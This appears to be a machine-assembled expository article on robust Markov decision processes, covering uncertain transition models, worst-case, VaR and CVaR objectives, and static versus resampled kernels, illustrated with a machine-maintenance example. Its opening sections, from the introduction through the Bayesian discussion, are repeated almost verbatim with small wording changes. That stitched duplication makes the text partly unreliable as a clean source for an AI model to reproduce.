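# Static and Dynamic Robustness in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Models

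## Markov decision processes with an uncertain transition model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of someone who acts repeatedly on a system that responds partly at random. Operations researchers used MDPs in the 1950s to plan inventories. MDPs are now standard in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from data, and in formal verification, which uses mathematics to check whether a system meets its specification. The classical theory assumes that the planner knows the probability of each transition between states. In practice, the planner usually has only estimates, and a policy that performs very well under them can perform poorly under the true probabilities.

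### States, actions and the return

An MDP has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. At each step the decision-maker observes the current state s and picks an action a. The system then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the decision-maker receives a reward r(s, a, s′). The table P of these probabilities is the transition model, often called the kernel. The process is "Markov" because the probability distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The definition also includes an initial distribution p₀ over the states and a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, which makes a reward t steps ahead count γ^t times as much as the same reward now.

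A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its return under the transition model P is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

ρ(π, P) = E[ r(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ r(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² r(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

The expectation is over all trajectories that π and P can generate together, so the return is a single number for each pair of policy and model.

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example that can be described as a machine that is either running or broken. A running machine earns 1 per period and is still running in the next period with probability x. A broken machine earns nothing and stays broken. Suppose the operator can choose between two actions when the machine is running. Pushing it earns 1 and leaves it running with probability 0.8, while nursing it earns 0.5 and leaves it running with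 probability 0.95. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9.

To compare the two, it helps to ask what each state is worth. The value function v(s) is the return of a policy when the system starts in state s. For a policy that depends only on the current state, it satisfies the Bellman equation:

v(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

A state is worth the reward expected now plus the discounted worth of wherever the system goes next. There is one such equation per state and all of them are linear in v, so matrix algebra solves them. Write P_π for the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under the policy, and r_π for the vector of expected one-step rewards. Then v = r_π + γP_π v, and therefore

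v = (I − γP_π)^(-1) r_π

The inverse exists because γ is below 1. It equals the infinite sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, whose terms contain the discounted probabilities of being in each state after zero, one, two and more steps. Weighting the values by the initial distribution gives the return, ρ(π, P) = p₀ᵀv.

For the machine, always pushing gives v(running) = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × v(running), so v(running) = 1/0.28 ≈ 3.57. Always nursing gives 0.5/0.145 ≈ 3.45, so pushing is slightly better.

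The Bellman equation for the best policy replaces the average over π(a | s) with a maximum over actions and is otherwise unchanged. Dynamic programming solves it by starting from any guess at v and repeatedly computing the right-hand side, using each result as the next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the unique solution. Starting from zero, the value of the running machine rises through 1, 1.72, 2.24 and 2.61 towards 3.57.

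### Policies and occupancy

Policies differ in the information they use. If a doctor is choosing a dose, for example, a stationary policy uses only the patient's current condition. A time-dependent policy, called "Markovian" in the literature, may also use the date, so the same condition can call for one dose in the first month and another in the sixth. A history-dependent policy may use everything observed so far, including how the patient responded to earlier doses. Each of these can be deterministic, prescribing a single action in each situation, or randomised, assigning probabilities to actions.

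When the planner knows the transition model P, history-dependent and randomised policies cannot achieve a higher return than stationary deterministic ones. Grand-Clément (2026), in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that some stationary deterministic policy achieves the highest possible return from every starting state at once, a result he calls the fundamental theorem of MDPs. Such policies are also the easiest to use. A history-dependent policy may need a record of the entire past, and a randomised one is awkward to explain to a clinician. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, add that randomising a patient's treatment outside a medical trial may be unethical. But the theorem depends on P being known. When several models are possible, the past can carry evidence about which of them is true, and both memory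 and randomisation can become valuable.

One more quantity will be needed. The occupancy of a state is the expected discounted number of visits to it under a given policy and model:

μ(s) = Pr(s₀ = s) + γ Pr(s₁ = s) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s) + …

Occupancies over all states add up to 1/(1 − γ), and the return of a stationary policy is the sum over states of occupancy times reward, μ(s) r_π(s). If the machine starts running and the operator always pushes, the running state has occupancy 3.57 and the broken state 6.43, which add up to 10. The reward is 1 in the running state and 0 in the broken state, so the return is again 3.57. The occupancy depends on the transition model as well as on the policy. If the survival probability is lower, then under the same policy the machine spends less of its discounted time in the running state.

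### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose the 0.8 comes from a log in which the operator pushed the machine ten times and it survived eight. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a probability. If the true figure is 0.7, pushing returns only 2.70, and the operator who trusted the log earns about a fifth less than nursing would have returned. An error of 0.1 in a single entry of P was enough to reverse the choice. Larger problems have thousands of entries, and the return depends on them through a matrix inverse, which is why Grand-Clément warns that a policy fitted to the empirical frequencies may do badly even under models close to them.

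More data would help, but often no more can be collected. Lobo and colleagues study the batch setting, in which the planner has a fixed log of past transitions and cannot experiment. They report that errors in the estimated model often lead to policies that fail catastrophically in deployment. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a survey that shares its title with the lecture notes, describes a similar problem in formal verification, where some systems have too many states for anyone to build the full model, so analysts sample it, which introduces sampling error.

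There are two common ways to put this ignorance into the mathematics.

The first is an ambiguity set 𝒫, which contains every transition model that the planner regards as possible. It might allow each probability to lie within an interval around its estimate, with narrower intervals where the log has more observations. It might instead limit the total error in each distribution over next states by bounding the sum of the absolute differences from the estimate. Or it might be a short list of complete models, as for a robot that will work in one of several known buildings. The set can let the probabilities at different states vary independently, which is called rectangularity, or it can link them. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, point out that separate intervals ignore dependencies between transitions that share a hidden cause. By modelling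 the shared quantities, they obtain substantially tighter estimates from the data.

The second way to represent the uncertainty is a probability distribution over transition models. A Bayesian planner starts with a prior and updates it on the log. A common prior, also used in *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026), is a separate Dirichlet distribution for each state-action pair. The Dirichlet is a distribution over lists of probabilities, and each observed transition adds one to the parameter for the corresponding next state. If the operator starts from a uniform prior, eight survivals and two failures produce a posterior for the survival probability with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.12. The return of pushing is 2.31 if the survival probability is one standard deviation below the mean and 4.61 if it is one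 above. With 800 survivals in 1,000 trials, the standard deviation would be about 0.013.

One can rarely write down and integrate a posterior over whole transition models, so Lobo and colleagues approximate it with a finite set of weighted sample models. Each sample is a complete table P, so any given policy has a definite return under each one, and the posterior over models becomes a weighted list of returns for that policy.

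A distribution over models contains more information than a set of models, because it weights the models instead of only including or excluding them. It also determines a set, its support, which is the smallest closed set with probability 1. But the support may be useless for defining a worst case. A Dirichlet posterior excludes no survival probability strictly between 0 and 1, no matter how long the log is, so the worst case over its support is a machine that breaks immediately. A sensible worst case therefore requires deciding which models to leave out.

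### Uncertainty about the model and randomness within it

An operator who knew the survival probability exactly would still not know how long the machine would last. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* uses two thought experiments to distinguish this uncertainty from uncertainty about the probability itself.

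## Markov decision processes with an uncertain transition model

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a planner who acts repeatedly on a system that responds partly at random. Operations researchers used MDPs in the 1950s to plan inventories. They are now standard in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from data, and in formal verification, which mathematically checks systems against a specification. The classical theory assumes that the planner knows the probabilities with which the system moves from one state to another. In practice, the planner usually has only estimates, and a policy that performs very well under them can perform poorly under the true probabilities.

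### States, actions and the return

An MDP has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. At each step the decision-maker observes the current state s and picks an action a. The system then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the decision-maker receives a reward r(s, a, s′). The table P of these probabilities is the transition model, which much of the literature calls the kernel. The process is "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. An MDP also has an initial distribution p₀ over the states and a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now.

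A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its return under the transition model P is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

ρ(π, P) = E[ r(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ r(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² r(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

The expectation is over all trajectories that π and P generate together, so the return is a single number for each pair of policy and model.

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example that can be described as a machine that is either running or broken. A running machine earns 1 per period and is still running in the next period with probability x. A broken machine earns nothing and stays broken. We can extend the example by giving the operator two ways to run the machine. Running it hard earns 1 and keeps it working with probability 0.8, while running it gently earns 0.5 and keeps it working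 with probability 0.95. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

To compare the two, it helps to ask what each state is worth. The value function v(s) is the return of a policy when the system starts in state s. For a policy that depends only on the current state, it satisfies the Bellman equation:

v(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

A state is worth the reward expected now plus the discounted worth of wherever the system goes next. There is one such equation per state and all of them are linear in v, so matrix algebra solves them. Write P_π for the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under the policy, and r_π for the vector of expected one-step rewards. Then v = r_π + γP_π v, and therefore

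v = (I − γP_π)^(-1) r_π

The inverse exists because γ is below 1. It equals the infinite sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, in which the term γᵗP_πᵗ gives the state probabilities after t steps, discounted by γᵗ. Weighting the values v by the initial distribution p₀ gives the return, ρ(π, P) = p₀ᵀv.

For the machine, always pushing gives v(running) = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × v(running), so v(running) = 1/0.28 ≈ 3.57. Always nursing gives 0.5/0.145 ≈ 3.45, so always pushing is slightly better.

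The Bellman equation for the best policy replaces the average over π(a | s) with a maximum over actions. Dynamic programming solves it by starting from any guess at v, computing the right-hand side, and repeatedly using the result as the next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the unique solution. From an initial guess of zero, the estimated value of the running machine rises through 1, 1.72, 2.24 and 2.61 towards 3.57.

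### Policies and occupancy

Policies differ in how much information they use to choose an action. When a doctor chooses a dose, for example, a stationary policy uses only the patient's current condition. A time-dependent policy, called "Markovian" in the literature, may also use the date, so the same condition can call for one dose in the first month and another in the sixth. A history-dependent policy may use everything observed so far, including how the patient responded to earlier doses. Any of these policies can be deterministic, with one action for each situation, or randomised, with a probability for each action.

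When the planner knows P, memory and randomisation do not increase the best achievable return. Grand-Clément (2026), in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves what he calls the fundamental theorem of MDPs, that a single stationary deterministic policy achieves the highest possible return from every starting state. Such policies are also the easiest to use. A history-dependent policy may need a record of the entire past, and a randomised one is awkward to explain to a clinician. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, add that randomising a patient's treatment outside a medical trial may be unethical. But the theorem assumes a single known P. When several models are possible, the past can provide evidence about which of them is true, and both memory and randomisation can become valuable.

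Occupancy gives another way to compute a return. The occupancy of a state is the expected discounted number of visits to it under a given policy and model:

μ(s) = Pr(s₀ = s) + γ Pr(s₁ = s) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s) + …

The occupancies of all states add up to 1/(1 − γ), and the return of a stationary policy is the sum over states of μ(s) r_π(s), the discounted time spent in each state multiplied by the reward there. If the machine starts out running and the operator always pushes, the running state has occupancy 3.57 and the broken state 6.43, for a total of 10. The reward is 1 in the running state and 0 in the broken state, so the return is again 3.57. The occupancy depends on the transition model as well as on the policy, so if the survival probability is lower, the machine spends less discounted time running under the same policy.

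### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose the figure of 0.8 comes from a log in which the operator pushed the machine ten times and it survived eight. Ten trials are weak evidence about a probability. If the true figure is 0.7, pushing returns only 2.70, about a fifth less than nursing, so an error of 0.1 in a single entry of P reverses the choice. Larger problems can have thousands of entries, and the return depends on them through a matrix inverse. Grand-Clément warns that a policy fitted to the empirical frequencies may not do well under other models, even close ones.

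More data would help, but often none is available. Lobo and colleagues study the batch setting, in which the planner has a fixed log of past transitions and cannot experiment. They write that errors in the estimated model often lead to policies that fail catastrophically in deployment. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a survey that shares its title with the lecture notes, describes a similar problem in formal verification. Some systems have too many states for anyone to build the full model, so analysts sample it, which introduces error.

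An ambiguity set 𝒫 can represent this ignorance by containing every transition model that the planner regards as possible. It might allow each probability to lie within an interval around its estimate, with narrower intervals where the log has more observations. It might instead bound the sum of the absolute differences from the estimate in each distribution over next states. Or it might be a short list of complete models, such as one for each environment in which a robot might have to work. The probabilities at different states may vary independently, a property known as rectangularity, or they may depend on one another. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, point out that separate intervals ignore the dependencies that arise when several transitions share a hidden quantity. They get substantially tighter estimates by modelling the shared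 quantities.

The alternative is a probability distribution over transition models. In the Bayesian version, the planner starts with a prior and updates it on the log. A common choice, used in *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026), is an independent Dirichlet distribution for each state-action pair. The Dirichlet is a distribution over lists of probabilities, and each observed transition adds one to the parameter of the corresponding next state. If the operator starts from a uniform prior, eight survivals and two failures produce a posterior for the survival probability with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.12. The return of pushing is 2.31 if the survival probability is one standard deviation below the mean and 4.61 if it is one standard deviation above. With 800 survivals in 1,000 trials, the standard deviation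 would be about 0.013.

A posterior over whole transition models is usually hard to work with directly. Lobo and colleagues approximate it with a finite set of weighted sampled models. Each sample is a complete table P, so any given policy has a definite return under each one, and the approximate posterior yields a weighted list of returns for that policy.

A distribution over models contains more information than a set of models, because it weights the models, while a set only includes or excludes them. A distribution also determines a set, its support, which is the smallest closed set that has probability 1. The support may be too large to give a useful worst case. For example, the support of a Dirichlet posterior includes every survival probability from 0 to 1, however long the log, so the worst case is a machine that breaks immediately. Getting a sensible worst case therefore requires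 deciding which models to exclude.

### Uncertainty about the model and randomness within it

Even an operator who knew the survival probability exactly would not know how long the machine would last. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, uses two thought experiments to separate this kind of uncertainty from uncertainty about the model. In the first, the experimenter runs one policy many times on a single MDP, and the total reward varies because the transitions are random. If the operator pushes a machine whose survival probability is exactly 0.8, one run in five ends after a single payment of 1, while about one in ten collects at least eleven payments, worth at least 6.86 after discounting. In the second, the experimenter draws several MDPs from the posterior, runs the policy many times on each, and compares the average rewards, which differ because the models differ. The survey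 calls the first kind of uncertainty internal and the second parametric; other authors call them aleatoric and epistemic. A longer log reduces only parametric uncertainty.

The distinction changes what a cautious planner should compute. Benyamine and colleagues compare the two objectives using a risk measure, a rule that turns a random quantity into one number. A planner who fears bad luck under a known P applies the risk measure to the random sum of rewards along a trajectory. A planner who fears that P is wrong first averages that sum over trajectories to get ρ(π, P), then applies the risk measure to its variation across models. The second calculation measures robustness to model error, and a policy that scores well on it may still have rewards that vary wildly from run to run.

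It is easy to confuse randomness within a model with uncertainty about which model is correct. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) notes that averaging the possible models produces a transition table that mixes both. Suppose the operator gives even odds to a machine that never breaks and a machine that breaks immediately. Neither model contains any randomness, but their average is a machine that survives each period with probability one half.

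### The worst case, value at risk and CVaR

Suppose the planner has drawn ten models from the posterior, all with equal weight, and computed the return of one policy under each. In ascending order the returns are

2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11

with a mean of 7. What single number should stand for the policy?

The most cautious answer is the worst case, the minimum of ρ(π, P) over the models considered, here 2. A robust MDP is the problem of choosing the policy whose worst case is highest:

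max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of ρ(π, P)

If the operator believes only that pushing the machine leaves it running with probability between 0.7 and 0.9, the worst-case return of pushing is 2.70, so the robust choice is to nurse it, which returns 3.45. If the true probability is 0.9, however, nursing returns less than pushing, which would have returned 5.26.

Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the highest return that the policy reaches with probability at least α. At α = 0.8, VaR is 5, because the policy returns 5 or more in eight of the ten models. Choosing a policy to maximise VaR is called percentile optimisation. Lobo and colleagues state the percentile objective in this form, but they also write VaR as a lower quantile, which is 4 for this list; the upper quantile used by Benyamine and colleagues is 5. The two quantiles can differ only when the cumulative probability is exactly 1 − α at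 some return, which happens easily with ten equal weights.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction 1 − α of the models. At α = 0.8 that means the worst two, and the CVaR is (2 + 4)/2 = 3. Where the fraction cuts through a model, that model counts in part: at α = 0.75 the tail holds two and a half models, and the CVaR is (2 + 4 + 0.5 × 5)/2.5 = 3.4. An equivalent formula, in which Z stands for the uncertain return, is

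CVaR = max over b of ( b − E[max(b − Z, 0)] / (1 − α) )

At α = 0.8, any b between 4 and 5 attains the maximum. With b = 4, for instance, only one model out of ten falls short, by 2, so the expected shortfall is 0.2 and the maximum is 4 − 0.2/0.2 = 3. CVaR equals the mean at α = 0 and falls to the worst case as α approaches 1.

The measures differ most in how they respond to a disaster. Replace the lowest return, 2, with −20:

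| Summary of the ten returns | Original list | Lowest return replaced by −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 4.8 |
| VaR, α = 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | 3 | −8 |
| Worst case | 2 | −20 |

VaR does not depend on how bad the returns below the quantile are. This is one of Lobo and colleagues' objections to percentile optimisation, which can therefore favour policies with disastrous outcomes in problems with heavy tails.

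All of these numbers rest on the unstated assumption that one model governs the entire run, since each return in the list is computed under a single sampled model. In the machine example, this means that the survival probability is fixed at the factory but unknown to the operator. If the probability instead varies from period to period, for example with fuel quality, no single entry in the list describes what the operator will face. An ambiguity set or a posterior does not specify whether the true model is drawn once, before the run begins, or again at every step.

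## Is the unknown model fixed, or does it change at every step?

A single probability distribution over transition models can describe two different fleets of machines. In one fleet, each machine keeps the survival probability it left the factory with, while in the other, the survival probability varies with the fuel. Yet the same policy can earn very different amounts from the two fleets.

Differences that arise in the factory create static uncertainty, where the model is unknown but stays the same for the whole run. With differences in fuel, the uncertainty is dynamic because the model may change at every step. Either chance or an adversary can drive the change. If chance draws a new model at each step, independently and from the same distribution, the result is a resampled model. An adversary instead picks the model at each step to make the policy do as badly as possible.

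### Two averages

Under static uncertainty, chance draws one model P before the run and the policy earns ρ(π, P). Averaging over the possible draws gives the static average return,

E[ρ(π, P)].

The planner computes a return under each model and then averages the returns. The dynamic average return reverses the order. The planner first averages the models entry by entry, which gives the mean model E[P], and then computes a single return:

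ρ(π, E[P]).

In the earlier example, the machine either never breaks or breaks immediately, with equal probability. The returns are 10 and 1, so the static average is 5.5. The mean model, with a survival probability of one half, gives a return of only 1/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.82.

Nothing in the formula ρ(π, E[P]) mentions a model that changes over time. The connection comes from a short proof.

### Why resampling is the same as using the mean model

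Benyamine and colleagues write the models in force at successive steps as a sequence P₀, P₁, P₂, … In the static case every P_t equals P₀. In the resampled case the P_t are independent draws from one distribution. Take any policy, even one that remembers all past states and actions, provided that it cannot observe the drawn models directly. Write h_t for the history up to step t. Once chance has drawn the models, the trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, … has probability

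p₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | h₀) P₀(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | h₁) P₁(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

To find the probability before the draws, average this product over them. Only the factors P₀, P₁, … are random, and they are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages:

E[ P₀(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × P₁(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … ] = P̄(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × P̄(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here P̄ = E[P] is the mean model. Multiplying the right-hand side by the policy's action probabilities gives the probability of the same trajectory under P̄. This holds for every finite trajectory, so the expected reward at each step is the same as under P̄, and the average return under resampling is ρ(π, P̄).

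An analyst who replaces each uncertain transition probability with its posterior mean and solves an ordinary MDP therefore gets the correct answer for a system that redraws its model at every step, though few analysts who do this believe their system behaves that way.

The proof requires the models drawn at different steps to be independent, but the rows within a single model can depend on each other because each step uses only the row for the current state and action.

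If the model is drawn only once, the same P appears in every factor, and the average of the product no longer equals the product of the averages. For example, a machine with unknown survival probability X lasts two periods with probability E[X²], which exceeds E[X]² by the variance of X. The relative gap grows with the number of periods. Benyamine and colleagues let X be uniform between 0 and 1. A machine with one fixed X then survives t periods with probability 1/(t + 1), while a machine whose X is redrawn every period does so with probability 1/2^t. For ten periods, these probabilities are 1 in 11 and 1 in 1,024.

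The failure also shows in what the operator can learn from the machine's survival. When X is fixed, a machine that has lasted nine periods is probably a good one, and it survives the tenth with probability 10/11. If X is redrawn every period, the nine survivals provide no information about the tenth, so the probability remains one half. The mean model gives one half in both cases, because an ordinary MDP cannot represent accumulating evidence about a hidden constant.

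The two averages do agree if the system never uses the same uncertain row twice and the rows are independent, because the factors are then independent even within a single draw. The equivalence holds only for averages. Under resampling, the expected sum of rewards still varies with the sequence of drawn models, and a planner cannot compute the CVaR of that variation from the mean model.

### Two worst cases

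The worst case defined earlier, the minimum of ρ(π, P) over the models P in 𝒫, is static, because the adversary chooses one model and must keep it. The dynamic worst case is

min over P₀, P₁, P₂, … in 𝒫 of ρ(π, (P₀, P₁, P₂, …)),

where P_t governs the transition at step t. The adversary could still choose the same model every time, so the dynamic worst case is never higher than the static one. It is a safe lower bound for a system whose model is fixed, but it may be too pessimistic.

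Course slides from 2023 on the website of PRISM, a tool for verifying probabilistic systems, give a small example in which the best action depends on whether the model can change between steps. A controller has to reach a goal in exactly two steps. Action a leaves the system where it is with probability p and moves it to the goal with probability 1 − p, and the controller knows only that p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Playing a twice succeeds if the system stays put and then moves. If p is the same both times, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which is at least 0.24. If p can change, the worst case is 0.4 at the first step and 0.6 at the second, and the guarantee falls to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Playing another action, b, twice succeeds with probability 0.2. To get the best guarantee, the controller should therefore play a if p is fixed and b if p can change.

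The example depends on its deadline. For discounted returns over an infinite horizon, the worst case with a fixed model is the same as the worst case with a model that changes at every step, under conditions on the policy and the set of possible models.

The distinction can matter even when the system never returns to a state it has visited before. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) shows this with an example based on a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. Let b be the fraction of all balls that are blue. The ball is not green with probability 1/3 + b, and a ball that is not green is red with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + b). The product of these is the probability of drawing a red ball, which is 1/3 whatever b is, because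 30 of the 90 balls are red.

Now let an adversary use one value, b, for the announcement and another, b′, for the colour. The probability of red becomes

(1/3) × (1/3 + b) / (1/3 + b′).

If the urn may contain anywhere from 15 to 45 blue balls, the probability of drawing red ranges from 0.20 to 0.56 under the dynamic reading, although exactly a third of the balls are known to be red. This happens even though no state occurs twice, because the same urn governs both stages but the dynamic reading uses a separate urn for each.

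Benyamine and colleagues show that if each step's model is drawn at random from a distribution whose support is 𝒫, the lowest return over all the sequences of models that can result equals the dynamic worst case. This is because independent draws can come arbitrarily close to any sequence an adversary might choose, however unlikely that sequence is. A resampled system therefore has the same average return as the fixed mean model, but the same worst case as a model that changes adversarially.

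### Where the terms come from

The modern terms date from the early 2000s, when two groups independently worked out how to plan against a worst-case model. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), distinguished stationary uncertainty, in which nature chooses the transition matrices "once and for all", from time-varying uncertainty, in which the matrices may change arbitrarily within their bounds. They thought it was much easier to estimate a confidence set for a process that does not change, but the resulting planning problem seemed hard to solve. A variant of dynamic programming solves the time-varying problem, but they thought it was difficult to define a meaningful confidence set for a constantly changing matrix.

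They built the ambiguity set as if the model were fixed, then solved the time-varying problem to bound the fixed one. This is a reasonable approximation, but the data analysis and the planning then rest on different assumptions about the same system.

Iyengar, whose report became a journal article in 2005, called the two versions the static model and the dynamic model. He wrote that the dynamic model is not appropriate for the many applications in which the transition probability is fixed and the decision-maker can only estimate it to within a set.

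Wang, Si and colleagues later distinguished adversaries by the information they can use, in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A history-dependent adversary can react to everything that has happened, while a Markov adversary can react only to the current state and time step. A time-homogeneous Markov adversary cannot use the time step either, so it must keep the same model throughout. Benyamine and colleagues made the corresponding distinction for models drawn at random, between static kernels, which are drawn once, and resampled kernels, which are drawn again at every step.

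| Source | One model for the whole run | A model that may change at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Nilim and El Ghaoui | stationary uncertainty | time-varying uncertainty |
| Iyengar | static model | dynamic model |
| PRISM course | static uncertainty | dynamic uncertainty |
| Wang and colleagues | time-homogeneous Markov adversary | Markov or history-dependent adversary |
| Benyamine and colleagues | static kernels | resampled kernels |

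Papers differ in what they call "stationary". *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2012) studies planners who know only a set of candidate distributions over models. According to Benyamine and colleagues, Xu and Mannor call the setting "stationary" when the true distribution stays the same over time, even though a new model is drawn from it at every step. Nilim and El Ghaoui would have called that setting time-varying. Xu and Mannor also proved that, if the draws are independent, letting the distribution vary from step to step does not change the optimal values or policies.

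"Static" has two other meanings in this literature. One describes a risk measure that the planner applies once, to the total return. The planner instead applies a nested risk measure at every step, to the current reward plus the already risk-adjusted value of the future. This distinction concerns how often the planner applies the measure, not how often the model changes, so a planner can apply a static risk measure to a resampled model.

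The other meaning comes from game theory. Li and Shapiro (2023), in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes*, contrast a static formulation with a game formulation. In the game, nature picks a model at each stage based on the history so far, while the controller simultaneously picks an action. In the static formulation, the planner evaluates a whole policy against the worst models for that policy. But Li and Shapiro give each stage its own ambiguity set, so the model can differ between stages even in their static formulation. Below, "static" means that the model stays the same throughout the run, except in the phrase "static risk measure".

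Researchers have studied the static average return under several names, which they introduced more or less separately. Benyamine and colleagues list multi-model MDPs, concurrent MDPs and multiple-environment MDPs.

### Which reading fits a real system

A patient's response to a drug is close to the static case. Someone who metabolises a drug slowly this month will probably do so next month, but the doctor does not know in advance how quickly a given patient metabolises it. The effects of the first doses are evidence about how the patient will respond to later ones. Treating the patient as a new random draw from the population at every visit discards that evidence.

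For other systems, the answer depends on how long the system takes to return to a state compared with how long its parameters take to change. Iyengar compares two mathematically identical routing problems in which the delays on the links are uncertain. A driver on a road network takes so long to return to the same junction that traffic conditions may well have changed, so the dynamic reading may be appropriate. A data network is much faster, and a packet can return to a node before the delays change.

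Unknown weather conditions can be fixed or changing, depending on the time span. Suppose a drone is flying through turbulence. If gusts are independent from one second to the next and the planner knows their distribution, they are ordinary randomness, and a single transition model already includes them. If the planner does not know how strong the gusts are today, the transition model is uncertain. The gust strength is roughly constant over a ten-minute flight but varies over a month of flights.

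Many systems combine a fixed unknown with a changing one. A patient has a constant metabolism but sleeps and eats differently every day. Let θ stand for the part that chance draws once, and suppose that, given θ, the daily models are independent draws with mean P̄_θ. The proof above then applies separately for each value of θ, and the average return is

E[ρ(π, P̄_θ)],

where the average is over θ. The planner can therefore average away the daily variation before solving, but has to keep the different values of θ apart. For the fleet, this means averaging over fuel quality within each type of machine and only then averaging the returns across types.

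A machine's survival probability falls gradually with wear, so it is not fixed, and it is not drawn independently each period because each value is close to the last. Letting an adversary pick any value at any time allows for gradual wear, but also for machines that abruptly deteriorate and recover. *Non-stationary Markov Decision Processes, A Worst-case Approach Using Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) studies an intermediate case in which the planner knows the current model but not how it will evolve, and the model can change only at a bounded rate.

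The bound can change which policy is more robust. Suppose the operator knows that pushing the machine now leaves it running with probability 0.9, and that wear can lower this to 0.7. If the decline can happen at any speed, the worst case is an immediate drop to 0.7, and always pushing returns 2.70, less than the 3.45 from always nursing. If the probability can fall by at most 0.01 per period, always pushing has a worst-case return of 4.58 and becomes the more robust policy.

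## Why the average of the returns differs from the return of the average model

When one model governs the whole run, the same unknown transition probability can appear many times in the probability of a single trajectory. The size and direction of the resulting gap between the static and dynamic averages depend on how the return varies with the transition probabilities. Under a fixed stationary policy, a model is a matrix P of state-to-state probabilities, and the value vector is v = (I − γP)^(-1) r.

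The rewards r enter this formula linearly, so if only the rewards were uncertain, the planner could average them before or after applying it and get the same number. The order matters for the transition probabilities because they enter through a matrix inverse. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, make this point about models estimated from data. Unbiased errors in the transitions bias the estimated value, whereas unbiased errors in the rewards do not, provided they are unrelated to the errors in the transitions. The inverse can also turn a small error in the transitions into a large error in the value, especially when the discount factor is close to 1.

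### One state with one unknown probability

Take the machine again, with only one way to run it, earning 1 per period. The operator knows that the survival probability p is either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal odds, and γ is 0.9. For a given p the return is

1 + γp + γ²p² + γ³p³ + … = 1/(1 − γp),

which is 1/0.55 ≈ 1.82 for the bad machine and 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26 for the good one. The static average return is therefore 3.54. The mean model has p = 0.7, so the dynamic average return is 1/0.37 ≈ 2.70.

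The difference comes from the powers of p, which make long survival more likely when p is fixed:

| Periods | Chance of still running, p fixed | Chance of still running, p redrawn each period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.0008 |

Nearly all the machines that survive for a long time are good ones. But the mean model treats every machine as mediocre, and nearly all mediocre machines fail within ten periods.

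Jensen's inequality extends this result beyond the two values 0.5 and 0.9. If a function f is convex, meaning its graph curves upwards, then E[f(p)] ≥ f(E[p]), and the inequality is strict when f is strictly convex and p varies. The second derivative of 1/(1 − γp) is 2γ²/(1 − γp)³, which is positive for every p between 0 and 1 when γ > 0. So for this machine the static average exceeds the dynamic average for any distribution in which p varies.

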